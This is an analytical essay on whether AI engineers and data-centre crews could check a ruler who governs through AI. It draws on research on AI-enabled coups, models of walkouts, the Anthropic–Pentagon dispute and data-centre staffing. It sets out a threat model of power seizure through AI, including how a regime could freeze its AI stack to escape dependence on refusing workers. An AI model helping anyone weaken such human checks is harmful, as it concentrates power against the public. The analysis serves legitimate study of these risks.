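# Keeping existing AI systems running, or advancing them, without human engineers

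## What is the difference between keeping AI systems running and advancing them?

An AI system in everyday use is a trained model running on specialised computers. Some people keep it running by operating its software, replacing failed parts and managing cooling and electricity. Others advance it by training more capable models or by designing and manufacturing faster chips, and they rely on a long chain of laboratories, factories and suppliers. The difference matters to researchers who study how a small group could take or hold power with the help of AI. A ruler who governs through AI depends on the people who do this work, and they can refuse. How many of them the ruler needs, and how soon their absence would cause problems, depend on whether the ruler wants the AI to improve or only to keep working.

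Suppose a government has a capable model, full data centres and a power supply, but its AI engineers walk out. The researchers who train models and the software engineers who maintain the service leave, while the technicians in the data centres and power stations stay. Research stops the same day, though a training run already under way might continue until a fault needs diagnosing. Officials can use the model for longer, because answering questions with a trained model (inference) doesn't change it. Problems come later, one at a time, as programs crash and don't restart, disks fill up and security holes stay open. By the following year, some of the chips have failed permanently. The model is as good as it was before the walkout, but it knows nothing of events since its training, and rivals' models may have overtaken it.

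In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to accept "all lawful use" of its technology. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it cannot control or shut down its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), as excerpted in Torre News' *Anthropic issues military AI 'kill switch' warning*, the company called the supplied model "static" and wrote that it "does not degrade or change on its own". The Pentagon said it was worried that the company might pull the plug at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Each side had an interest in its own version, but both can be partly right, because the installed copy stays as it is without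 Anthropic's help but the Pentagon gets a better one only if the company delivers it.

In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, the lawyer Roland Trope explains that the department has tried to reduce that second dependence by seeking intellectual property rights that would let it modify and upgrade military AI systems with or without its contractors. Even with those rights, it would still need to find people who can do the work.

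### The layers of the AI stack

The AI stack is everything an AI system depends on. Five layers have to work whenever someone uses the system: the model, the serving software that passes it requests and returns its answers, the chips, the data centre and the power supply. The chips are accelerators, such as graphics processors, which are built for AI computation. Model training, chip design and chip factories supply these five layers.

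| Layer | Work that an unchanged service still needs | Work that it can skip |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Storing copies; reloading one if another becomes corrupt | Training a successor |
| Serving software | Restarting failed processes, fixing bugs, closing security holes | Rewriting it for speed or new features |
| Accelerators | Monitoring and resetting them; swapping failed units for spares | Installing a newer generation |
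| Data centre | Running cooling and networks; repairing pumps, fans and cables | Building more halls |
| Power supply | Fuelling and switching; repairing generators, lines and transformers | Adding capacity |
| Model training | None | All of it |
| Chip design | None | All of it |
| Chip factories | None while spares last | All production |

The layers age in different ways. A model is a file of numbers, and a perfect copy costs almost nothing, so it needs operating but hardly any repair. Software does not wear out either, but it still needs maintenance because attackers find new holes and the programs it connects to change. Accelerators wear out physically, and when one fails for good a technician has to replace it, so keeping them running eventually depends on a factory that makes new ones. Cooling and power equipment wears out too, but its spare parts come mostly from industries that a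 country would want to keep for other reasons.

A data centre can rely on more engineers than those who work in the building. Chris McLean, a data-centre consultant, told IEEE Spectrum that six engineers now run what might once have taken 60, and that outside specialists do more and more of the critical maintenance. This is one consultant's impression, but if he is right about the outsourcing, an owner who kept the six engineers and lost the outside firms would lack people the data centre needs for critical maintenance.

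### Upkeep, advance and the frozen stack

Upkeep means operating and repairing trained models and installed hardware without making new models or chips. Advance means training more capable models or making new chips. A frozen stack is an AI stack that runs on upkeep alone, with its capabilities unchanged.

Under these definitions, a factory that makes an exact duplicate of a failed chip is advancing AI systems. This may seem odd, since the owner ends up no better off than before. It counts as advancing because making even an old design requires the whole factory, its equipment suppliers and their specialists. A ruler who freezes AI at its current level hopes to stop worrying that these people will refuse to work.

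Replacing a chip with a spare from storage is upkeep, because the spare existed before the freeze. An owner who buys spares before a break with the engineers can keep the systems running longer afterwards, but the stock runs down, so it only delays the need for a factory.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a comparatively small set of examples, is harder to classify because it changes the numbers that make up the model. The sensible test is whether the owner gets a new capability. If a ministry changes its forms and engineers fine-tune the old model so that it can keep processing them, that is upkeep, because the system already did that job. If they fine-tune it to do something it never could, that is advancement. Both take the same skills, so a regime whose system needs frequent adjustment has to retain some people who know how to train models, or hand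 the job to AI. Whoever does the fine-tuning also gains some control over the system, because fine-tuning can produce a model that acts against its developers' rules.

Engineers, or AI systems themselves, could also run more copies on the same hardware by distilling a model into a smaller one or making its code more efficient. A regime that did this would no longer have a frozen stack in the strict sense, because its total capacity would be growing.

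Workers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have made a similar distinction in planning how to withhold their work. In spring 2026 its UK staff voted to unionise out of concern about military uses of their work, and their demands included an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Fortune, 2026). They also considered "research strikes". Garrison Lovely, quoting the Guardian in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, reports that staff would hold back work likely to improve core products such as the Gemini assistant significantly, but would keep making lesser updates to avoid detection. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Such a strike would hold back improvements to Gemini while its upkeep continued. Users might not notice for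 months, and a ruler satisfied with what Gemini could already do would have little reason to mind.

### The engineers' check

The political argument comes from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They observe that even dictators rely on soldiers to supply force, officials to carry out decisions and a broad workforce to produce wealth. A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of these people, and some of them will balk. They count human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders among the crucial checks on power throughout history.

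Advanced AI could remove a leader's reliance on other people. If AI systems and robots can do the work of soldiers, officials and labourers, a leader can fill those posts with systems loyal to him alone. Strikes and civil disobedience then lose much of their force, because the work continues without the strikers. Eventually, the leader can do without even the allies who helped him gain power. The argument explicitly assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and machines that can do physical work. This is a demanding assumption, since such AI would be far beyond the systems of 2025.

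*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies, without assuming that anyone is plotting. It argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. Even regimes that did abhorrent things relied on people, so those people kept some influence, and a system that could not meet basic human needs would eventually collapse.

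Suppose a ruler has replaced his soldiers and clerks with machines that run on an AI stack. He still needs engineers and technicians to work on that stack, and they may refuse. This limit on his power is the engineers' check. Its strength depends partly on the minimum crew, the smallest number of people who can keep the system from falling below the level of service its owner needs. A ruler can pay, watch or threaten 50 people far more easily than 50,000.

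A ruler's need for engineers is also a narrower check than the need for conscripts that it replaces. A conscript army draws on the whole population, while the people who maintain an AI system may be a small, well-paid group with interests of their own. A commentary in Tech Policy Press on replacing civil servants with AI warned that power would concentrate with those who control the system's "maintenance, upkeep, and upgrades". Engineers could use this power to restrain a ruler, but they could as easily sell their cooperation, so the check protects the public only if enough of them are willing to refuse.

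Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the check that human employees provide to weaken inside AI companies first. They argue that once AI can develop AI, companies could replace their human researchers, perhaps leaving only senior leaders with access to the most capable systems. They recommend that employees keep influence over AI development even after AI systems can do their jobs. Lovely similarly argues that researchers at leading companies are irreplaceable today but will lose that leverage if AI research becomes fully automatic. His argument is about research, which advances AI systems. The work of keeping them running could be automated on a different schedule.

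### Adequacy, parity, supremacy and self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed a vocabulary for how far machines can manage without people. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she asks how much a sector's output would fall if the people vanished, and separately how much it would fall if the machines did. In farming, her example, yields would probably drop by well over 90% without machinery. They would drop by 100% without people, because the machinery needs people to run it. The two losses need not add up to 100%, since people and machines make each other more productive.

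Write $Y$ for a sector's output with both people and machines, $Y_M$ for its output with machines alone and $Y_H$ for its output with people alone. Her three thresholds are then:

- Adequacy: $Y_M > 0$. Machines alone produce something, however little.
- Parity: $Y_M > Y_H$. Removing the machines costs more than removing the people.
- Supremacy: $Y_M > Y$. Removing the people raises output, as it would in chess, where a human partner only gets in the computer's way.

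Cotra had earlier used a test for the full automation of AI research that fits on the same scale. If the leading AI company dismissed all its technical staff, its rate of progress should slow by less than 25%, or $Y_M > 0.75\,Y$. She places that somewhat beyond parity. On present figures, $Y_M$ is zero for farming. When she wrote, she thought it was probably still zero for AI research too, because agents working without people would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She was not sure of this, and pointed out that the moment of adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its research to systems that could barely do it.

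She applies the thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production. AI production includes chips, chip factories, the makers of factory equipment, power plants and whatever else goes into "producing and running AI systems". Because this sector combines upkeep with the manufacture of new chips, we cannot infer from a date for production adequacy when machines could manage upkeep alone.

Self-sufficiency is a more demanding idea. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) defines it by asking whether AI systems, with their chips, robots and industry, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In her account, the systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment they run on to avoid powering down. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and build data centres and power plants. To keep growing,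 they would have to find new materials and energy sources, and in time discover new science.

Keeping a frozen stack running takes only part of what that first stage requires. The stack doesn't have to grow, so it doesn't need mines, wafer plants or lithography machines. It also doesn't have to last indefinitely, because a ruler may care only about the next ten years, and stored spare parts might last for some or all of that time. Nor does it have to run with every human dead, since the ruler is alive and can use any crew he can hire, persuade or coerce. Cotra allows that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

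In one respect, the frozen stack requires more than adequacy, for which even a tiny output is enough. A ruler who polices a country through AI needs his machines and remaining crew together to deliver at least some minimum level of service, $s$. Machines that were barely adequate at upkeep would not be enough unless his needs were very modest or his crew made up the difference.

Opinions differ on the size of the crew. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk magazine, Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. The two also discuss a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which an AI directs a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces to do physical jobs. Lee thought this stage could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would need tens of millions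 of workers. His examples were mines, logging and telephone poles, scattered jobs in which a machine does 99% of the task and someone has to be on site for the rest. Many of these jobs involve making and extending things, so a ruler who gave that up could cut some of them, but power lines and network cables would still need workers.

The claim at issue relies on upkeep taking less work than advancement. A regime that wants better AI needs its engineers until machines can do research and make chips without them. If it were content with the AI it already had, it would need only upkeep, and the engineers would lose their power to check it much earlier, as soon as machines and a small, compliant crew could keep the existing system above the level the regime requires.

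## When does a refusal to work stop an AI system?

The people who run an AI system can restrain a ruler by quitting only if the loss hurts him before he finds others to do the work. That depends on how many leave and whether the system declines faster than he can replace them.

### Time to failure and time to replace

Suppose $N$ people do one kind of work on the system, and the minimum crew for that work is $m$. If $k$ of them walk out and the ruler has $b$ trained substitutes at hand, he is short of people only when

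$$N - k + b < m, \quad \text{that is,} \quad k > N + b - m.$$

An employer with far more staff than the minimum can lose most of them before the service suffers.

Even a large enough walkout may take time to have an effect. Call the time to failure, $T_F$, the time between the walkout and the moment when the service falls below the level $s$ that the ruler needs. Call the time to replace, $T_R$, the time he takes to bring the crew back up to $m$, whether by hiring, training, sending in soldiers or giving the work to machines. The walkout binds if

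$$T_F < T_R,$$

and the ruler then goes without the service he needs for a period of $T_R - T_F$. If he can replace the strikers sooner than the service fails, he never goes without it, and they have lost their jobs for little.

Spare capacity lengthens the time to failure, $T_F$. If a system without its crew loses a fixed share $f$ of its original capacity each day, and the regime needs a share $s$, then $T_F = (1 - s)/f$. At a loss of 2% a day, a regime that needs 80% of the capacity has ten days, and one that needs 40% has thirty. Real faults are less regular, and one serious cooling failure could stop the service immediately. If the service takes two months to fail, strikers need enough savings and resolve to hold out that long before they have any bargaining power, unless the threat alone is enough.

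### Researchers, operators and technicians

Suppose a ministry runs a trained model in its own data centre and needs 80% of its capacity. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of real crews.

| Group | People | Minimum crew | Substitutes at hand | Smallest walkout that leaves the ministry short | Time to failure | Time to replace | Time without the needed service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
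| Researchers | 200 | 0 | 0 | None | Never | 2 years | None |
| Software operators | 60 | 20 | 5 | 46 | 10 days | 90 days | 80 days |
| On-site technicians | 40 | 24 | 4 | 21 | 60 days | 30 days | None |

The operators restart failed programs and fix bugs in the serving software. At least 46 of the 60 have to leave to deprive the ministry of the service it needs. That takes a lot of agreement, but if they do leave, the ministry goes without that service for 80 days, or 60 days if it can make do with 40% of capacity. Even 60 days is a long time if it uses the system to direct its police.

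The ministry would be short of technicians if only 21 left, but their walkout would fail. The ministry can hire electricians and cooling engineers from other industries within 30 days, and the building can run for 60 days without the technicians. But a pump failure in a heatwave could cut that to a few days, and if the operators left as well, nobody could move work away from the broken machines.

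If all 200 researchers leave, service continues unchanged and only work on the next model stops. Their strike puts no pressure on a ruler who is content with the model he has. But if he needs a better model, perhaps because a rival's army has one, the time to failure is about zero and the time to replace the researchers is two years, so they have more power over him than his operators do.

The two refusals also harm a ruler at different times. He loses service he is using now when operators refuse to work, whereas a refusal by researchers deprives him of capability he would have had later, a loss that grows with each month that rivals move ahead. A ruler who faces protests this month can deal with the researchers afterwards, but he can't postpone a failure of the system he relies on to contain the protests.

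### The Iranian oil strikes, 1978–79

Oil workers in Iran began to strike in September 1978, as a revolutionary movement grew against the Shah, according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent* reported that in the biggest stoppage of that autumn, 37,000 workers cut output from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the government lost some $60 million a day. Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, puts normal output at 5.8 million barrels a day and November output at 1.1 million. By either account, production fell by at least three quarters. In December, the national oil company was beginning to restore normal output when a new slowdown immediately cut it by 2 million barrels a day, according to The Harvard Crimson (1978).

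The time to failure was close to zero, because oil income stops almost as soon as pumping does. The time to replace was long. The Shah never found workers who could replace the strikers, and foreign specialists were leaving the country. Industry sources in Bahrain expected full production to take five or six weeks to return after the strike ended, so even a settlement would not have restored his income immediately.

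The strikers were a small part of Iran's workforce. Weekly Worker's article puts direct employment in oil at about 2.3% of the country's 3.54 million workers, or some 80,000 people, and at 4.5% with subcontractors. A small group was enough because its work paid for everything else. If an AI system did the work of a regime's soldiers and clerks, the regime would similarly depend on the small group that operated it.

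The comparison has limits, partly because the oil workers struck during a national revolt. In the same period, 11,000 Iran Air employees grounded all of the airline's 162 daily flights, and demonstrations had brought the economy close to a standstill. It is therefore impossible to tell from this case how the Shah would have fared against the oil workers alone. The strike also involved tens of thousands of people across an industry, whereas a data centre's crew may number in the dozens. An AI service would also usually decline over days or weeks instead of stopping like an oil field.

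### The US air traffic controllers, 1981

American air traffic controllers also did work that seemed impossible to interrupt, but their 1981 strike failed. About 11,400 of the 17,272 controllers walked out on 3 August, according to *Air Traffic Control System*, an investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return. Airways, citing the controllers' employer, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reports that the strike initially grounded about 35% of the country's 14,200 daily commercial flights. The FAA dismissed about 11,400 people, and 440 later won their jobs back on appeal.

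The rest of the system kept running. *More Than a Labor Dispute*, a journal article on the strike, reports that some 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers staffed the towers and radar centres. This crew of about 5,900 was a third the size of the earlier workforce, and the NTSB put the system's capacity at 75% to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedule. Two thirds of the controllers had left, but service stayed at a level the government would accept.

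Replacing all the strikers took much longer. Time reported that the FAA was training 1,800 new controllers a year and planned to triple that number. Replacing everyone it had dismissed would have taken more than six years at the old rate and just over two at the new one, or longer if some trainees failed. But this didn't help the strikers, because a reduced service needed far fewer people than the full workforce, and the government already had enough qualified people to run one.

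The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later testified that the FAA had believed before the strike that it had more controllers than it needed. Few employers can be sure how few workers they need until people leave. The strike also had harmful effects that the number of flights didn't reflect. At the time of the testimony, the system still had fewer controllers than in 1981 and far fewer fully qualified ones. Most staff the GAO surveyed rated safety as adequate or better, but supervisors worried about keeping it that way, and the GAO concluded in its 1986 report *Aviation Safety* that safety had declined since the strike.

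For AI, the case is evidence that an owner can survive a large walkout of operators if he can ration the service and has qualified people outside the striking group. A regime could similarly limit its AI to the police and the army and leave schools and hospitals without it. It is less clear whether the regime would have qualified replacements. The FAA's supervisors knew the same equipment and procedures as the strikers, but the software that runs an AI service changes quickly, so a manager who used to run it may soon be out of date. This matters less if the stack is frozen, because old knowledge then stays useful for longer.

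### The threat at OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's staff got their dismissed chief executive back without stopping work. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, and Microsoft soon offered him a new team. Employees then wrote to the board that they might resign and follow him unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by Monday afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of that day. Altman had his job back before the week was out, Hetzner (2023) reported in Fortune.

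Their success depended partly on what each of them knew about the others. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, explains the general problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, so they obey whoever they expect everyone else to obey. A minority can therefore take over an army that mostly opposes it, as long as its opponents can't find out that they are the majority.

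Engineers who dislike an order are in much the same position. In the example above, an operator who joined ten colleagues in walking out would lose his job and change nothing, but if he joined fifty, the strike would work. The same people with the same opinions might therefore strike or keep working, depending on how many others they expect to join. A published count of signatures helped OpenAI's employees because it showed each of them how many had already committed. A ruler who controlled what his engineers could say to one another would make such a count much harder to produce.

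The staff also risked less than the controllers had, because those who resigned could expect jobs at Microsoft, which had the money and computers to continue their work. Engineers in a country where the regime controls every large employer would have no such offer. Investors were also pressing the board, so the outcome cannot be credited to the employees alone.

Only a handful of people resigned, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The mass departure never happened, so we can't tell from the episode how long the company's services would have run without staff. The company's value lay largely in models it had yet to build, which a mass resignation would have taken away. Researchers have this kind of power, but it would matter much less to an owner who wanted no further models. The employees used their power to restore a chief executive whom his board had tried to remove. Engineers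 can therefore protect a leader from the people who are supposed to oversee him, as well as restrain him.

### When companies refuse

A supplier can withhold things that its individual employees can't, and how soon a refusal affects the system depends on what is withheld. A cloud provider runs the customer's system on its own machines and can end the service, so the system may fail very soon. If a supplier withdraws a software licence, continued use becomes unlawful, but the software doesn't necessarily stop. If it refuses to supply updates, the system keeps working but its unrepaired faults build up. Refusing spare parts has no effect until something breaks.

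Iran experienced this slower kind of refusal after its revolution. An American boycott left the oil industry short of spare parts, and operators reportedly stripped some facilities to keep others going, according to MERIP (1980), a magazine on Middle Eastern politics. The strikes of 1978 had cut output within days, whereas the boycott wore the industry down gradually. Outsiders found it almost impossible to tell whether Iran was meeting its official target of 3.5 million barrels a day. If no new AI chips were available, the equivalent question would be how quickly the installed ones fail.

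The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, is the closest thing to a test of whether a refusal to work can stop an AI model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used its model. A monitoring tool in the government version scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

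A delivered model would therefore probably have stayed usable, at least for a while, if Anthropic had cut off all help. The department went on using Claude, including in operations against Iran, for more than seven months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its removal on 27 February, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. But Anthropic never cut off its help. In a March statement, it offered to keep supplying models at nominal cost, "with continuing support from our engineers", for as long as the transition took. The firms that hosted the model also kept working with the department. Claude ran inside Maven, a military data platform operated by Palantir, and a refusal by Palantir would probably have been more serious. The case therefore shows that a model can stay in use after a dispute with its developer, but not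 how long it would last if every supplier withdrew.

The Pentagon's replacement of Claude gives a rough idea of how long it takes to change suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal to put its own models on classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting, and a source close to Palantir called exchanging one model for another simple, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. The work around the model took longer. Staff had to remove each connection to other software, obtain security approvals for the new system and learn where it made mistakes. They also had to check that the replacements worked as the military expected, as Defense One (2026) reported, and the Pentagon had to ask its own commands how much they used Claude because it didn't know. Hegseth had allowed six months, and the department finished in October, about a month and a half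 late. It might have moved faster if Claude had stopped working, so seven months is probably a high estimate for a customer in a hurry.

The department had also insisted that Anthropic keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding its own contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department would not have needed that period if it could have replaced the model immediately.

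A developer can also influence a model after delivery through the training it gave the model beforehand. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate order that excluded Anthropic from the department's contracts. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still concluded that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if the company had no further access, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The two courts applied different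 statutes. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

A model that declines certain tasks remains a nuisance to a ruler after its makers have gone, and it is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on people continuing to refuse. How strong this control is remains hard to judge from this dispute. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, found in 2025 that its commercial version of Claude refused some prompts, and that Anthropic then worked with its partners to resolve the problem. Because the agency had the company's help, its experience doesn't show how a customer would manage without that help.

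States can also pressure a company in ways they can't easily pressure a crowd, because a company has contracts, property and executives that a court order can target. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel firms to supply goods for national defence. However, a company forced to cooperate may still fail to deliver if its engineers refuse to work.

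Hegseth also argued that the department had many vendors who had never raised such concerns. The headcount condition applies here to companies instead of workers. If four companies sell models that are good enough and a government needs only one, all four must refuse to deny it a model. According to Scientific American, OpenAI at first accepted the government's terms, then hastily added limits on surveillance after a backlash from the public and its own employees. A company's refusal may therefore depend on whether its staff are willing to refuse.

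### Does a small crew make the check weaker?

A ruler can vet, pay and threaten a small crew more easily than a large one, and members who object are easier to single out. People who refuse to work are safer in large numbers, partly because a ruler who punishes them all loses their work.

A small crew also has less margin for refusals. Suppose each member has a 10% chance of refusing an order, independently of the others, and the system can keep running without a fifth of its crew. With ten people, the chance that three or more refuse is about 7%. With a thousand, the chance that more than 200 refuse is practically zero, because the share who refuse will almost always be close to 10%. Each of the ten also has wider access to the system than one worker among a thousand, so a member who turned against the regime could do more damage.

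If the ruler can vet staff and choose ten people who each have only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that three or more refuse drops to about one in 9,000. The weakest part of this estimate is the assumption that they decide independently. People who work together every day hear the same news and influence one another, and three friends can agree to stop work together.

A refusal by a large group depends even more on agreement among its members. The chance that 200 people out of a thousand would each refuse independently may be negligible, but OpenAI's staff went from a few hundred signatures to nearly everyone in a day. The danger to a ruler with a large crew is therefore a rare, sudden and almost total walkout, whereas with a small crew it is refusal by a few individuals whom he knows by name. He can make a mass walkout less likely by keeping people from learning what their colleagues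 think.

Davidson's example of a broad refusal comes from Ghana, where a military government handed power back after dissatisfaction spread through society. The country couldn't function well unless people outside the army cooperated. If AI replaced most of them, the remaining crew would have to provide the check that the whole society once did.

Whether a few people could stop an AI system by refusing to work depends largely on how long it would take to replace them. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as a case of officials refusing an order they thought unethical. President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating Nixon. The resignations did Nixon great political harm but did not stop the order, because it needed only one signature and the next official in line dismissed the prosecutor the same evening.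 Ten operators would fail in the same way if any competent engineer could learn their work in a week, but they could stop the system for months if nobody else could diagnose its faults. Even a ruler who had chosen those ten for their loyalty would have no one to replace them if they changed their minds.

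## Who keeps a data centre running, and can machines do that work?

An AI system also depends on people who never touch its software. Technicians replace broken parts, and other staff keep the power and cooling running. Developers of the largest data centres expect to employ a few hundred such people at each site, far fewer than they need to build the site. But these figures leave out many of the people the site depends on. Companies have begun to test robots that could take over some of the work.

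### The work on site

Data-centre technicians look after the computers and the cables between them, while facilities staff look after the building. Quartz lists facility engineers, heating and cooling technicians, mechanics, security staff and specialists in controls and monitoring, citing the Uptime Institute, which surveys data-centre operators. Facilities staff service the backup generators, watch the cooling and electrical systems, and respond when something fails. Some work on switchgear, the heavy equipment that routes power around the site and cuts it off when there is a fault. A site with its own power plant also needs people to run the turbines.

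Software fixes many computer faults without a technician. Facebook (2020), now Meta, explained that its system issued a ticket for manual repair only when it could not fix a hardware failure itself. New equipment made this harder because the system did not yet have rules for the new faults, so it sent out tickets with no diagnosis or the wrong one. A frozen stack would have less of this trouble because no new types of machine would arrive, but ageing machines might still fail in unfamiliar ways.

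Much of a technician's day consists of simple steps in a fixed order. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens at Microsoft when a network link fails. The technician first reseats the transceiver, the small plug-in part that connects a cable to a machine. This means pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in, which works surprisingly often. If the fault returns, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the optical cable, which may contain eight or more fibres that all need inspecting. The technician then replaces the transceiver, and after that the cable, which usually means laying new fibre in the trunks beside and above the racks. If that fails too, the technician replaces the network card or the switch. Technicians repair servers in a similar way, by turning them off and on, reseating parts and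 swapping boards.

These steps are awkward to carry out because cables sit so close together that moving one can cause faults in those next to it. Most physical repairs take days, though technicians deal with the urgent ones in hours.

Most cloud services can wait that long because they have spare equipment. AI clusters have fewer spares, because duplicating every network link between the accelerators would cost too much. Hong and colleagues warn that one broken link could take a significant part of a cluster offline. An AI data centre might therefore decline faster than an ordinary one after its technicians left, especially if each job runs across many machines.

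### How many people it takes

Any job that someone has to cover day and night takes several people. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee on a 40-hour week works at most 2,080 of them, or perhaps 1,800 after holidays, sickness and training. One post therefore needs

$$\frac{8{,}760}{2{,}080} \approx 4.2 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{8{,}760}{1{,}800} \approx 4.9$$

people. If a site always wants two technicians, an electrician, a cooling engineer and a guard, it needs between 21 and 25 employees to fill those five posts.

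The best-documented example is Stargate Abilene, a complex in Texas that developers are building to supply OpenAI with computing power. The developers must create at least 57 full-time jobs, according to city documents seen by Bloomberg. Quartz explains that they accepted this contractual minimum in return for tax relief. Companies have good reason to promise only as many jobs as they are sure to create. The rules count a job as at least 1,600 hours of work a year, so 57 jobs would cover about ten posts around the clock.

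In early 2025 Abilene's development agency expected about 100 jobs from the first phase, and Crusoe, one of the developers, expected more than 100. A year later the estimate for the finished complex was about 300, according to Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026). The last figure is probably the best of the three because it is the most recent and covers the whole site, but it is still a forecast.

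Crusoe planned 200 megawatts for the first phase and 1,200 for the whole site. The contractual minimum works out at one person for every 21 megawatts, the first-phase estimate at one for every two, and the later figure at one for every four. At one person per four megawatts, a 100-megawatt site would have 25 employees, enough to staff about five posts around the clock. A 20-megawatt site would have five, enough for only one post, so in practice small sites need more people per megawatt.

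Other large projects expect similar numbers. An AI data centre usually has 15 to 300 staff, according to an analysis by Data Centre Geeks cited in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The magazine also reports that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana will have 1,000 permanent jobs, while Quartz puts the number at about 500. The two figures may refer to different stages of the plan.

| Site | Permanent staff | Basis | Construction workers | Builders per permanent worker |
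|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 57 | Contractual minimum, from Quartz | 4,000 at peak | 70 |
| Stargate Abilene | About 300 | Forecast for the finished site, from Construction Owners | About 6,000 | 20 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | About 500 | Company's expectation, from Quartz | About 5,000 | 10 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,000 | Forecast, from Information Age | 7,500 | 7.5 |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | Up to 600 | Company's plan, from Quartz | 2,000 | 3.3 |

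A ruler who freezes his AI needs the permanent staff but not the builders, so at these sites he would need somewhere between a third and a twentieth as many people, leaving aside the contractual minimum. The Uptime Institute's 2024 survey found that 51% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, which suggests that replacing a data centre's crew would take time. But if construction stopped, thousands of electricians and mechanics who knew such buildings would be looking for work, and he might be able to hire some of them as replacements.

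These numbers show how many people companies hire to keep customers satisfied, not the minimum needed to keep a data centre running. Data centres commonly aim to be available more than 99.99% of the time, which allows less than an hour of failure a year. Anyone who could tolerate a day's failure each month could run one with fewer staff, just as the FAA kept most flights going in 1981 with a third of its controllers. No operator has published the smallest number of people it would need.

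### Who the headcounts leave out

Data centre staffing figures depend on whether a company counts contractors. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centres, according to a report it published in April 2024, and expected to have 791 by the end of 2026. Only the second number includes contractors, so we can't tell how much of the increase is growth.

Counts of permanent jobs also leave out the outside firms that do some of the critical maintenance. Some of a data centre's own staff may also work remotely. According to IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*, 11% of advertisements for data-centre technicians and engineers in 2025 were for remote work, up from 6% in 2024. Some of the people a ruler needed might therefore live in another country.

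The site also needs electricity, fuel and water. Abilene's permanent staff include turbine operators, but not the people who produce the gas, maintain the pipelines, or run the electricity grid and water system. Construction Owners notes that the site will still use some water, though developers say it will use less than other data centres. Someone also has to deliver diesel for the backup generators.

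Job estimates for a planned data centre in Queensland, where Anthropic will be the main tenant, vary widely. Information Age calculated that a site of that cost would have about 700 permanent jobs if it matched the Data Centre Geeks average. The project's backers say it will support 1,400 direct jobs and 2,100 indirect ones, five times as many in total. But the indirect jobs include gardeners, whose work has little effect on whether the computers keep running. OpenAI used a much wider definition when it claimed that a five-gigawatt campus would create or support more than 44,000 jobs in Texas, because it included construction and the jobs that workers' spending would create.

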